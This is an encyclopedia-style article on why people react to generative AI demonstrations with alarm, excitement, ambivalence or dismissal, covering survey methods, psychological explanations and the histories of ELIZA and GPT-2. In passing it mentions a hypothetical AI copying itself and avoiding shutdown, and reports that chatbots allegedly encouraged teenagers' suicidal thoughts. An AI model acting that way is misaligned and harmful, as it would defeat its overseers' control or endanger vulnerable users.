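# Public reactions to impressive generative AI: why people split between alarm and excitement

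## What counts as a reaction and how it is measured

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) produces text, images, video, code or mathematical proofs on request. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, such systems have repeatedly surprised people. Some feel alarm, some feel excitement, many feel both, and others see little worth reacting to. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists study these reactions through opinion polls, computer analysis of online posts, experiments and case studies.

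Most generative systems that answer in words use a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far, and further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both work this way. An AI agent is a language model that has been given a task and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. It works through many steps, using the result of one action to choose the next, so it can book a flight as well as suggest one.

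A demonstration here means any public showing of what an AI system can do, such as a release, a staged demo, a viral example or a solved problem. It most directly affects a person's capability belief, which is what they think AI can do now or will be able to do soon. Whether this is good news is a separate judgement, so two people can watch the same clip, raise their estimate of what AI can do by the same amount and come away with opposite feelings.

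### Four reactions

Alarm is a reaction in which worry about AI's effects outweighs hope, and excitement is the reverse. Ambivalence means that hope and worry are both strong, or that they are equal. Dismissal is the view that the demonstration shows little about what AI can do or will become. Unlike the other three, dismissal is a belief about capability and doesn't directly indicate hope or worry. Somebody can dismiss a chatbot as unimpressive and still worry a great deal about employers who overestimate it.

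Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1997), in *Beyond Bipolar Conceptualizations and Measures*, argued that positive and negative evaluation are separate processes that can rise and fall independently. By that account, measuring alarm and excitement takes two ratings. Someone who rates high on both is ambivalent, and someone who rates low on both is indifferent. The usual scale, with alarm at one end and excitement at the other, records only the difference between them.

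A hypothetical respondent, Ruth, keeps the books for a small building firm and watches an AI agent reconcile a month of invoices in a few minutes. She would love to be rid of that work, and she can also imagine losing her job. On a scale from 0 to 10, her hope is 7 and her worry is 8. A pollster who asks only whether she is more excited or more concerned will count her as more concerned, along with people who are very worried and have no hope at all. If another pollster adds the option "equally concerned and excited", Ruth will choose it, since 7 and 8 feel much the same to her, and she will count as ambivalent even though her views haven't changed.

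The middle option can also hide how strongly people feel. Ruth's brother has hardly thought about AI, with a hope score of 1 and a worry score of 2. He may well choose the middle answer too, and he and Ruth would both score minus 1 on a two-ended scale. Priester and Petty (1996) gave the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, a conflict that a "neutral" mark on such a scale would hide.

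Offering a middle answer can substantially change a poll's results. Kalton and Schuman's *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a 1982 review of experiments on questionnaires, reported that it raised the share of neutral replies by between 15 and 49 per cent in one series and by between 10 and 20 per cent in another. In some of those studies, the people who moved to the middle came proportionately from both sides, so the balance of pro and anti stayed the same. But the balance changed in two of three comparable experiments by Kalton's own team. Dropping the neutral replies from a poll with a middle option therefore does not reliably show what a forced choice would have given.

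People who report both alarm and excitement may really feel both, or they may just be ticking both boxes. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, tested whether such mixed feelings are real with 177 cinema-goers in Ohio and the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set largely in a concentration camp. They questioned some people before the film and others after it, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling and for a strength rating only after a yes. Before the film, 10 per cent reported feeling both happy and sad, compared with 44 per cent after it. Students moving out of their dormitories and students graduating showed similar increases compared with ordinary days. Reports of feeling calm and tense together did not rise in the same way, which suggests these people weren't simply in a mood to say yes.

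The rival view, as Larsen and colleagues describe it, is that people cannot feel happy and sad at the same moment. But by their account, even its defenders accept that people can evaluate something outside themselves as both positive and negative, and an attitude to AI is that kind of evaluation. Researchers studying reactions to AI face a bigger problem, because Larsen and colleagues expect mixed feelings to be unstable and often short-lived. If the same is true of feelings about AI, a survey in the week of a startling release would find more ambivalence than one a month later, and the date of the survey would matter as much as the wording of its questions.

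Researchers who build questionnaires about AI disagree on whether to score positive and negative attitudes separately. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, used answers from 1,406 people in Britain to cut their scale to ten items, and they keep the two scores separate. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, object that acceptance and fear are arguably two poles of one spectrum, and offer a twelve-item scale with a single score. A single score is easier to handle and may work well for ranking people from hostile to keen. But it cannot distinguish Ruth from her brother, because someone who agrees with both the hopeful and the fearful items gets the same score as someone who gives neutral answers to all of them.

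*Beyond Positive or Negative* (Song, Hu and Li, 2026) offers some evidence that the distinction between ambivalence and dismissal matches real groups of people. It surveyed 379 first-year university students in China and used a statistical method to sort them into four groups by the pattern of their answers. One group, 6.1 per cent of the students, combined a high opinion of AI's abilities with high anxiety about it, which is close to ambivalence. Another, 37.2 per cent, combined a low opinion of AI's abilities with little sense of threat, which is close to dismissal. The ambivalent group has only about 23 students, and the researchers chose the labels themselves, so the shares are a poor guide to other people. But the study does show why a question about concern and excitement will miss dismissal unless the pollster also asks what people think AI can do.

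### Polls

A poll records a sample of people's answers to fixed questions, and its value depends first on how researchers recruited those people. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. In the United States, they usually pick home addresses and write to them. For an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys.

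In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) tested the accuracy of probability-based panels and opt-in samples for Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation. They gave the same questionnaire to three of each, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the answers on 28 topics, such as voting and receiving government benefits, with high-quality official figures. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points on the 25 topics with figures for that age group. This is a reason to be cautious about opt-in polls of what young people think of AI.

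Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click through for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a later test that asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about things that could not be true. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10 per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent gave a false answer to at least one of four such questions. Removing these respondents reduced the error somewhat. Matching respondents to voter records, another common remedy, slightly increased it because the people removed were mostly genuine. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, so an opt-in poll that asks "Do you use AI every day?" or "Does AI worry you?" is likely to overstate both daily use and worry.

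Probability samples can be biased too. All three panels in Mercer and Lau's study overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who take part in civic life are also more likely to take part in surveys. Few of the people researchers approach end up answering, which is also a problem. In the June 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members sampled replied, or 86 per cent, but the rate is 3 per cent when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. Weighting can only partly correct those differences. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew, acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Do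 AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* that opt-in polls sometimes match probability polls on the opinion of all adults, and that a badly weighted probability poll can be far off.

A single round of interviews cannot show cause, even with a perfect sample. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity. That optimism may make people like AI, good experiences with AI may make them optimistic about science, or a comfortable income may do both. The data fit all three explanations, so Flanders and Nungsari make no causal claim. Trust raises the same difficulty. Some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it, and others because they distrust those institutions and would rather deal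 with a machine. The survey has no question that distinguishes these motives.

Repeating a poll gives only limited evidence of how an AI release affected opinion. If worry rises between a March survey and a June survey, a striking model released in April may be the cause, but so may layoffs, an election campaign or a summer film about robots in the same months. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, rules out a change in who answered but not the influence of other events. A change in the question's wording can also shift the results.

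### Posts, experiments and cases

Sentiment analysis works on what people write unprompted. Researchers collect posts, such as those that mention a new model by name, and use a program to sort them into positive, neutral and negative. The simplest programs count words from a list of positive words like "great" and negative words like "awful". Others learn from posts that people have already labelled, and recent ones use a language model. Careful researchers also have people label a few hundred of the posts by hand and report how often the program agrees with them.

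The method is fast and can follow the mood hour by hour around a release, which no poll does, but its labels are crude. "Terrifyingly good" contains one bad word and one good one, so a word counter may label it neutral when the writer is in awe. A word list tends to score "Great, there goes my job" as positive. A complaint about the subscription price counts as negative although it has nothing to do with alarm. Most such programs also repeat the mistake of the two-ended scale by placing each post on a single line from negative to positive, so Ruth's post, half delight and half dread, would probably be labeled neutral.

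The larger problem is who writes the posts. People choose their platform and whether to post, so any collection of posts is an extreme opt-in sample. People with strong feelings have more reason to write, so indifference hardly appears. A user who posts fifty times counts fifty times, automated accounts count as well, and a platform's ranking system affects which posts other people see and answer. A count of posts can show that a forum's tone became more negative on a particular day, but it can't show the mood of the forum's silent readers or of a country.

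A survey experiment can show what causes a reaction. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a simple version, in which researchers write two forms of a question, randomly assign one to each respondent, and compare the answers. In 2005, 51 per cent of Pew's respondents favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44 per cent favoured letting doctors "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Because the wording was assigned at random, the two groups were alike on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the wording. A researcher studying AI can vary a demonstration instead. Half the respondents watch a system solve a hard problem, the other half watch something unrelated, and everyone then answers the same questions about hope, worry and what AI can do.

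An experiment can assign participants to groups at random without sampling them at random from the population. Many researchers recruit from opt-in panels, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but the size of the effect may differ in the population at large. Experiments also usually report an average effect, which can hide a split in reactions. If a clip makes half of its viewers more hopeful and the other half more worried by the same amount, the average does not change, and a careless reader may conclude that the clip had no effect. Only subgroup analysis or separate questions about hope and worry can detect such a split.

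Participants in survey experiments typically answer within minutes of seeing the material, before anything has contradicted it. The effect may be gone by the following week, and researchers can only find out by surveying the same people again, which costs money and loses some of them. The setting is also artificial. Participants watch a clip to the end because that is the task, but at home they might scroll past it, meet it through a friend's mocking comment, or see a rebuttal an hour later. A survey experiment therefore shows how a demonstration can affect people who attend to it, and the effect may be much smaller on a public that mostly pays only partial attention.

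Case reports are the least systematic kind of evidence. They include interviews, essays, memoirs and press accounts of how one person or profession reacted to a particular event. They give reasons in people's own words, including reasons that no questionnaire writer had thought of, and they may be the only evidence for events before modern polling. They cannot show how common a reaction was, because a mathematician who feels despair or delight and has somewhere to publish may write an essay about it, while colleagues who feel little write nothing. In accounts written years later, writers who know how things turned out may also wrongly remember having expected it.

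## Explanations of why people split

Two people may react in opposite ways to the same demonstration because they disagree about what the system can do or who will gain from it, or because only one of them trusts its owners. One may already have disliked AI, or may be influenced by how others in the room react. Each explanation has its defenders, and several can apply to the same person. They lead to different predictions about whether another demonstration would bring the two people's views closer together or push them further apart.

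### Different beliefs about capability

People may split because they disagree about what AI can do, in which case evidence should narrow the split. Someone who thinks a language model is a clever autocomplete will feel differently about it from someone who expects it to do most office work within five years, even if both want the same things from life. A popular version of this explanation is that unimpressed people have only tried old or free products. Another is that people judge an AI system as if what is hard for people were hard for it, a habit called human projection, which can lead two viewers to draw different lessons from the same success.

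The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* examines whether beliefs about AI's capabilities explain the split. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with a strong record of predicting events. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent.

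Yet the two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Asked how likely AI was to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 90 per cent and the worried group 88 per cent. They differed much more on what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

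Near-term events were also unlikely to settle the disagreement. Answering one of the best questions the participants found for the period to 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. That figure is an average over possible answers, so a rare and dramatic event could still move people a lot. The sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments, but they would change their views if, for instance, evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. General progress in capabilities and near-term economic effects mattered much less to either side. The result is a poor guide to public opinion because there were only 22 participants, and most of the worried ones were recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism community. It does show that people can agree that AI will become very capable and still give estimates of the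 danger that differ by a factor of hundreds.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong reached a similar conclusion from much more material in *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026). They used three language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and recorded each pair's basic disagreement, the point where the two arguments first diverged. On human extinction, forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises but 25.7 per cent of the basic disagreements, while statements about present facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the disagreements. On jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the basic disagreements.

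Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree on what today's systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, as they have with other technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that there is no second chance after an extinction.

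*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the public debate to "folk theories" of how technology changes history, which are metaphors and rules of thumb more than technical knowledge. The sceptics in the forecasting project relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is about a particular AI system, so a single impressive result may leave both intact.

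### Different stakes

Another explanation is that people agree on what AI will do but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Ruth, the hypothetical bookkeeper, and her employer could watch the same agent reconcile invoices and both conclude that it can do her job, which would lower his costs but could leave her without work. People may also worry about what others stand to lose. A well-paid surgeon, for example, may fear AI's effects on clerks. Political scientists use the term sociotropic concern for this kind of worry about society or other people rather than oneself.

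Koçak and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Altman expects a richer society and sees no cause for concern, while Dalio expects the gains to go mostly to a few people and wants governments to treat displaced workers as an emergency. In a harsher version of this explanation, people accuse their opponents of arguing for their own financial gain. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, calls some pessimists "self-interested opportunists", meaning company heads who would make more money if regulation kept new competitors out. The same accusation applies equally well to AI investors, who gain from public excitement.

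Koçak and colleagues provide only limited evidence against the idea that people split according to their stakes in AI. They found that disagreements about what is desirable were rarer than expected in the debates on extinction and jobs. But they classify beliefs about who will gain as beliefs about cause and effect, so they can count a dispute over stakes as a dispute over causes. They also study only what speakers say, and few podcast guests will say that their views serve their financial interests.

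People who disagree about whether fast AI progress would be good can move further apart when they all come to think it more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nadia rates fast progress +5 and Owen rates it −5, on a scale from very bad to very good with slow progress at zero. Multiplying each rating by the probability that person puts on fast progress gives an expected value, a rough measure of how hopeful or worried they should be. If both put the probability at 10 per cent, their expected values are +0.5 and −0.5, and a pollster might think neither has strong feelings. If both raise it to 80 per cent, their expected values become +4 and −4.

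Then a demonstration convinces Nadia and Owen that fast progress is 60 per cent likely. Nadia moves to +3 and Owen to −3. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 6, even though they saw the same evidence and changed their forecasts by the same amount.

| | Probability of fast progress | Rates it +5 | Rates it −5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already convinced pair | 80% | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Nadia and Owen, before | 10% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
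| Nadia and Owen, after | 60% | +3 | −3 | 6 |

The same demonstration would widen the gap much less between the pair who were already convinced. Evidence that moves someone from 10 to 60 per cent multiplies their odds by 13.5, from 1:9 to 3:2. The same multiplier would move the convinced pair from 80 per cent, or odds of 4:1, to about 98 per cent, and widen their gap from 8 to 9.8. Most of the new disagreement therefore appears among people who had not taken AI seriously before.

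Different beliefs about how fast AI will progress can also be enough to split people, but a demonstration can close this kind of split. Suppose everyone rates slow progress at +2, because it means handy tools, and fast progress at −5. Someone who puts 10 per cent on fast progress has an expected value of +1.3 and is mildly hopeful, while someone who puts 80 per cent on it has an expected value of −3.6 and is alarmed. If a demonstration raises the first person's estimate to 80 per cent, the gap closes and both are alarmed.

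### Feeling before judgement

In the arithmetic above, people make a forecast, attach a value to it and arrive at a feeling. Some psychologists think the feeling often comes first. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they were. The ratings could mostly be reduced to two dimensions. One was dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for those that seem new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Lay people's judgements of risk were most closely related to dread, whereas experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths.

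Slovic also argued that the public reacts to what an event signals about future harm. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond their families, because people understand railways. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Generative AI is new, even its makers understand it imperfectly, and films and warnings by scientists have linked it to catastrophe. By Slovic's reasoning, a demonstration that harms nobody could still alarm people if they see it as such a sign. His account is less useful for explaining why others are delighted.

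The affect heuristic can explain both alarm and excitement. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it, because this is easier than weighing pros and cons. People who like a technology will then judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it will do the opposite. Finucane and colleagues point out that actual risks and benefits, by contrast, tend to go together, since nobody tolerates a very dangerous activity that brings no benefit.

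Their first experiment put half of 54 Australian students under time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. The students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and the hurried half had about five seconds for each rating. Students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it, and this link was stronger among the hurried students (an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12). For alcohol, the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

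A second experiment gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. A text arguing that nuclear power was safe lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not argue for any benefits. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45 per cent of cases and the opposite way in 23 per cent.

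Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got broadly the same result, except that reading about low benefits did not make people see more risk. They caution that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling is the cause, and that people may simply be reasoning. The text on nuclear safety, for example, mentioned that every plant has federal regulators on site. A reader could infer from this that the industry is well run and likely to deliver what it promises, without feeling much.

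The affect heuristic does not easily explain ambivalent people, because a single overall feeling should not produce high ratings for both risk and benefit. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveys support for military AI in nine countries, measures the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately for this reason. Even in Finucane's study, students who were not rushed rated risk and benefit almost independently. The heuristic may describe people's first reaction to a viral clip better than the view they hold after a year of using the product.

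A looser version of the same idea explains the split by temperament. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who now warns that it could end humanity, has attributed the split between technological optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he said his own worry came from being "mildly depressed". A remark to a journalist is weak evidence, though the replication by Efendic and colleagues found signs that people's passing mood can affect how closely they tie risk to benefit.

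### Trust in those in control

A very capable AI system could be used to cure patients or to spy on them, and which use people expect may depend on how much they trust whoever runs it. If so, a more impressive demonstration would please those who trust the owners and frighten those who do not. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a question of this kind, how well society would respond to the dangers of advanced AI, among the main sources of disagreement between the worried forecasters and the sceptics.

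*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a nationally representative American survey from 2023, distinguishes trust in AI systems, in the companies that make them and in the institutions that govern them. A person can easily trust one and not another. For example, someone might rely on a chatbot's tax advice and still suspect its maker of selling their data.

The surveys so far show modest links between people's views of AI and their trust in institutions or experience with the technology. In *LLMs for health* (2026), each additional point of trust in institutions was associated with a 0.14-point higher rating of the benefits of health chatbots. People who had heard of chatbots but never used them rated the benefits 0.42 points lower than users did. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), people who thought they could tell when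 AI was involved found automated decisions more helpful and fairer. The paper treats that confidence as a stand-in for human oversight, which is a stretch, since people who can spot an automated decision may not be able to overrule it. People more familiar with the technology were more accepting of it but also saw more risk.

None of this establishes that trust in institutions comes before a favorable view of AI. People who like chatbots may come to think well of the institutions that offer them. Flanders and Nungsari also allow that some people may welcome AI because they distrust institutions.

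### Cues from other people

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes the best-known argument that people look to each other before reacting. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. The students tried to look calm because they didn't want to seem panicky, and they took each other's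 calm as reassurance.

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building by creating common knowledge. Everybody hears the bell and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a bell, which is usually a drill or a fault, yet people walk out for the bell and hesitate over the smoke. He concludes that they hesitate mainly because they fear embarrassment, although their hesitation looks like doubt about the fire.

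Yudkowsky compares AI demonstrations to smoke, which can never serve as a fire alarm because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". The first impressive feats that machines achieve tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, was a more serious sign because it relied on more general methods. But people could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected, and he saw no way to prove them wrong short of artificial general intelligence itself.

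He also did not expect experts to give a timely warning. By his account, leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stops feeling difficult, and when the systems seem truly clever in conversation. He thought all of these signs would come too late. He also recalls asking a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, one suggesting a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. He took this as a sign that the panel's earlier confidence had been a performance for the audience.

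He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on the right response. If acting now would then feel quite different, their discomfort was not caused by uncertainty about the date.

Later events partly support Yudkowsky's view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has passed several milestones once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, the Turing test and driving cars, but most people did not see them that way. However, a reader of the original essay reasonably objected that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A society could in principle agree on a milestone beforehand and rehearse its response. Yudkowsky's prediction is also hard to refute, because he allows that a general panic could happen and says in advance that it would be a coincidence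 based on terrible reasoning. The smoke experiment concerned a few minutes of physical danger among strangers, whereas people have had years to talk about AI with those they know.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They argue that news media, campaign groups, institutions and friends strengthen or weaken messages about a risk as they pass them on. By this account, a programmer whose colleagues are all frightened and a nurse whose colleagues never mention AI could react very differently to the same AI clip, each in a way that is normal for their circle.

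Following others can also be sensible. For both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute project, one of the most informative questions about their own future views was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants may want to fit in, but they may equally believe that well-informed friends would have good reason to change their minds.

### Telling the explanations apart

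A good first step would be a survey experiment that measures people's hope, worry and beliefs about what AI can do, before and after a demonstration. If differences in those beliefs drive the split, people's feelings should converge as their forecasts do. If stakes or trust drive it, their forecasts should converge while their feelings move apart, as Nadia's and Owen's do.

To separate the effects of stakes and trust, researchers could show everyone the same medical system and tell some that a public hospital runs it and others that an advertising company does, while keeping the patients' benefits and the price identical. They could then hold the owner constant and vary who gains, for example by saying the savings go to shareholders or toward shortening waiting lists. If reactions changed with the owner but not with who gains, that would suggest trust explains them.

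Researchers could test the affect heuristic by recording how much people like AI weeks before a demonstration. If those who dislike it then rate the same performance as less capable, their feelings may have shaped their beliefs about AI's capability. Prior knowledge could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to change people's feelings without changing the facts, perhaps by adding a pleasant or menacing voice-over to the same clip. Putting a time limit on half of the answers would show whether haste strengthens the effect, as it did in a 2000 study.

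If social cues lead people to hide alarm for fear of looking foolish, they will admit to more of it in an anonymous questionnaire than in front of colleagues. Telling them truthfully that many colleagues are worried should also make them readier to speak up or act, without changing their forecasts about AI. If their forecasts change too, they are treating other people's opinions as evidence.

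## Reactions to earlier demonstrations, from ELIZA to GPT-4

The evidence on how people reacted to the early demonstrations comes from papers, news stories, blog posts and public arguments, as nobody ran experiments of this kind at the time. It begins with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose inventor came to dislike how people used it.

### ELIZA

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program he had written that held typed conversations in English. The program looked for a keyword in each sentence, split the sentence around that word according to a template, and joined some of the pieces to a stock phrase. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" and printed "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to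 an earlier remark.

ELIZA's most famous script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient therefore reads understanding into the replies, and will often explain away an odd one to protect the feeling of being heard.

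Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum thought this showed how easily a machine can create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of good judgement, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there". A year later, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. At the time, he offered this as proof of how well the program kept up its illusion. But he objected that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings, and he had already replaced it with a new version, for which he wrote a script that would reveal them.

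By 1976, Weizenbaum saw the same incident as a warning. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers named this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there. The term covers both people with a false belief about what they are talking to, like some of Weizenbaum's subjects, and people who confide in a program without that belief, as his secretary did.

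The evidence for the effect in 1966 is weaker than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum's subjects were instructed to imagine a personal problem and pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and he noted that the conversations quickly broke down when they left that role. Eliza Archaeology also found several versions of the best-known transcript, a young woman's talk about her boyfriend and her parents, with signs that someone tidied it for print. Nobody has firmly identified the woman or the secretary, and neither left her own account. The secretary may simply have wanted privacy, as people do when they write a diary.

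Psychiatrists saw programs like ELIZA as a way to treat more patients. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed a similar system and suggested that it could handle "several hundred patients an hour" (quoted by eMHIC). Kenneth Colby had worked in a large state hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths, like telephone booths, offering computer therapy for a few dollars a session.

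Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy changed. In 1967, he thought technical problems would delay it for a very long time. In his 1976 book, he argued that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. The two men disagreed about what would make it acceptable, so a better program would not have settled the argument.

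ELIZA never had a clinical trial, and it took other technology to test the hopes and fears it raised. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* cites a 2025 study in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. It also reports that parents of teenagers who killed themselves blame chatbots for encouraging suicidal thoughts.

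Weizenbaum's 1966 paper also opened with an early description of what people now call the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine does it. He wrote that programs can dazzle even experts until someone explains them in plain language. The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to do this to ELIZA, and the demotion was fair. ELIZA's success at passing for human showed that fooling people is a weaker test of intelligence than it looks. But explaining a program does not always change how people behave toward it, as the secretary's case shows.

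### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, the model could continue almost any opening, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI admitted that it had picked the samples by hand and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It estimated that the model succeeded about half the time on familiar topics. It kept the full model private because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a version 8 per cent of the size instead, and called the decision an experiment.

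The press was immediately alarmed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a made-up bulletin in which Russia declared war on the United States. The Guardian told readers in a headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. Others were delighted. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander saw the beginnings of a model of the world in a muddled Tolkien pastiche and a rambling school essay on the American Civil War. The pastiche included Aragorn and Gandalf, although the prompt had named only Legolas and Gimli. Alexander compared the text to a dream, right in outline but wrong in detail.

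Specialists in language processing were mostly unimpressed by GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that every lay person he had spoken to was stunned, while academics in the field largely thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's secrecy was a bid for coverage. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not surprising" and expected any of dozens of labs to produce the same within a month or two. A reader who studied health communication replied that Lipton might have lost perspective. The reader had followed machine learning since the 1980s but had no idea that programs could now write such long, coherent passages.

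Part of the split therefore came from how recently people had looked at language models. Lipton had seen each advance of the previous year, so GPT-2 did little to change his view of what these programs could do. Somebody who remembered the programs of five years earlier saw all the progress at once. This differs from the AI effect, because Lipton was saying that the progress was ordinary, not that writing coherent prose had stopped being a sign of intelligence.

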